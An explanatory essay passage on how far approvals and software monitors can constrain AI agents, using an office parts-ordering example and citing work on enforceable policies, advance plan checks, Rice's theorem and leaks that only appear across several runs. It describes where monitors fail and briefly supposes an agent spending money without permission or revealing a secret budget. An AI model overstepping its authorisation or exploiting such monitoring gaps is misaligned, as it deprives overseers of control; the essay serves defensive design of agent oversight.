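The limit of one attempt also has to hold after a crash. *Beyond Approved Actions* describes a system in which an approval stays used even if the software fails before it finishes, so restarting can't create permission for a second payment. A crash at the wrong moment could therefore leave the manager without parts and with an approval that no longer works.

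The approval doesn't guarantee that the company will get the parts, because the price may be too high, a colleague may change the order, or the supplier's site may be down. The approval also doesn't guarantee that the price will be a good one within the limit, or that the supplier will deliver what the company paid for. The installed program may still behave badly later, when someone runs it with network access.

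For one $560 order, this preparation would probably cost more than it saved. It makes more sense if the company can reuse the database status, payment limits and confined folder for hundreds of orders.

### What software can enforce while the agent runs

The rewritten plan relies on software that watches what the agent is about to do and stops it if necessary. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that such a monitor, if it sees only the steps taken so far, can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A breach of a safety property is visible in a single run after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it.

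In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor stops the program the next time it tries to send a message. The office could use the same rule to keep the agent from sending email after it has read the customer list.

"The supplier delivers the parts" isn't a safety property. However long the manager has waited, the parts could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite record proves that the supplier has broken the rule. Schneider discusses a similar case, in which a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

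Adding a deadline turns the delivery requirement into a safety property, because anyone can check on Saturday whether the parts arrived by Friday. A monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource.

Agents are further limited because many of their actions can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Software that could hold a payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this rule. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot, because it can't retract a payment if no confirmation comes, and blocking every payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed. The office plan has the same limitation, so it can only alert the manager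 if the payment company doesn't answer.

Ray also distinguishes conditions that software can calculate from those it has to judge. A program can add up payments and compare the total with a limit. But it needs a judge to decide whether an email contains personal information, and that judge sometimes makes mistakes. A stricter judge misses fewer emails with personal information but blocks more harmless ones. For the information available to the judge, there is a best possible trade-off between these errors, and combining several judges that use the same information can't improve on it. The manager can therefore have a guarantee about the $600, but only an error rate for "a reasonable hotel".

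### What a check in advance can add

Someone who checks a fixed plan in advance can examine every branch, including those the agent may never take, while a monitor sees only one run. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If an agent's plan omits the approval step, a monitor may detect the omission only after the agent has spent a long time analysing an alert. Checking the plan beforehand reveals the omission immediately, and the agent can propose a different plan.

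Advance checks can also test a plan against rules that require something to happen. Software could confirm, for instance, that every path through the office plan ends with an updated order record or an alert to the manager. This shows only that the plan contains those steps, which might still fail if, for example, the database is down when the agent reaches them.

Hamlen and colleagues compare the practical tradeoffs of checking a program in advance and monitoring it as it runs. A check in advance doesn't slow the program, and it finds a problem before the program has done anything. A monitor may find the problem halfway through and have to undo the earlier steps. But some rules that a monitor can enforce are impossible to check in advance for every program.

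### Code that nobody has seen yet

Suppose the manager wants the agent to run whatever version of the script is newest at 9:20, so that the company gets the latest fixes. Nobody can read that version at 9:00. The manager might instead approve any script that an automatic checker finds safe at 9:20, but no checker can be right about every script.

No checker can always determine whether a script will ever email the customer list. For any program M, we can write a script that runs M with email switched off, then switches email on and sends the list. This script sends the list if and only if M finishes, so a checker that always worked could determine whether any given program finishes. Determining this is called the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

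Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs or no programs have. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

As Hamlen and colleagues explain, a monitor can stop a program when it is about to do something forbidden. The monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Blocking network access prevents any script from emailing the customer list, including scripts that nobody has written yet, so the manager can get a guarantee at 9:00 about code that won't exist until 9:20.

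That guarantee covers only what the script does to the outside world. The script could still install an ordering program that calculates the wrong quantity, and the confinement wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people or software from judging particular scripts, and most installation scripts are much simpler than the programs in the proof. A checker can also reject anything it can't show to be safe. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a checker that accepts only programs that finish within 100 steps. Every accepted program will finish, but the checker also rejects good programs that take longer.

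Schneider describes another approach, proof-carrying code, in which the supplier sends a proof along with the program. Finding a proof can be difficult, but software can check it before running the program. The manager could approve any future version that came with a valid proof that it never used the network. This would let fixes through without a new approval, but someone would first have to state the required property precisely, which is much harder for "installs the ordering program correctly" than for "never uses the network".

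### Permitted steps that add up to something forbidden

Guarantees about individual steps don't always combine into a guarantee about the whole task. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent whose disclosures could each be acceptable but together exceed what the user had agreed to. The disclosures exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked how the actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked their combined effect eliminated the problem.

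Some leaks can't be seen in a single run. In another of their examples, a scheduling assistant is allowed to tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday if the user's other appointment is a confidential job interview, and Wednesday if it's an ordinary meeting. Either offer is acceptable on its own. The leak comes from the difference between them, because someone who knows the pattern can work out the reason from the day.

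Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can catch a leak of this kind. Each run is acceptable by itself, so flagging it would be a false alarm. They also showed examples to nine language models, which almost always approved the individual actions but identified the problem when given both runs together.

The office has a similar problem if the manager wants to keep the $600 limit secret. An agent that opens negotiations at $550 when its limit is $600, and at $4,500 when its limit is $5,000, reveals its budget through its opening offer. Reading the agent's program in advance can help, because a reviewer can see whether the opening offer depends on the limit.

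An even simpler option is to keep the budget limit from the part of the agent that writes to the supplier, though the agent may then negotiate less well. Hamlen and colleagues hide a secret file from an untrusted program in the same way. They change the program so that its list of files leaves out the secret one, and the program then can't react to the file's existence.

The wider problem remains unsolved for ordinary agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no system that reliably connected the safety of individual actions with the safety of whole tasks at scale.

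### Is approval worth asking for without a guarantee?

Most approvals that people give agents today guarantee very little, but there are still reasons to ask for them, and one is consent. An agent that spends the company's money without permission has overstepped, even if the manager would have agreed. The manager can also consent to a risk, as someone does when they hire a builder on an estimate instead of a fixed price, but the manager has to know about the risk. If nobody mentioned that the script could change before 9:20, the manager probably didn't agree to run a changed one.

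Approval also creates a record of who decided what. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that a recorded approval can be genuine but out of date, and that an approved action may never have run or may have had an unknown result. The paper recommends that the record of the effect refer to the same object and action as the approval. A record of the original office plan would show only that the manager agreed to run "the supplier's script", which could make the manager look responsible for code that didn't exist at the time. A record of the rewritten plan would include the script's hash, so an investigator could tell whether the agent had run the approved version.

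Approval can also filter out bad plans. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 plans are bad, and people judge them as accurately as they judged single actions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. With the plain prompt, they would approve about 28 of the bad plans and 871 of the good ones, so about 3.1% of approved plans would be bad, down from 5% before review. With the clearest display, about 1.5% would be bad. Real reviewers would probably do worse because they seldom see a bad plan. Even so, halving the number of bad plans would be worth some of the manager's time.

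The main objection is that approval makes people too confident. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model had refined it but didn't get better at judging whether it was correct. Explanations improved people's accuracy but barely changed their trust. *Plan-Then-Execute* warns that people may overlook a wrong step if the plan sounds plausible.

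Better displays can reduce overconfidence. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy better when the display gave them more information. Their average Brier score, a standard measure of the mismatch, fell from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.143 with the clearest display.

False confidence in an approved plan does more harm when approval replaces other safeguards than when it adds to them. If the payment company enforces the $600 limit anyway, a careless review of the plan can't cost the company more than $600. If the company removes the limit because a manager reads every plan, it has replaced a guarantee with a check that misses many bad requests. Products can encourage this replacement, as Claude Code does when accepting a plan also reduces the number of later questions.

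An approval request could reduce false confidence by listing what is still undecided. For the original office plan, the manager would see that the script might change before it runs and that nobody would have reviewed the new version. Many managers would then ask the agent to save a copy of the script first.
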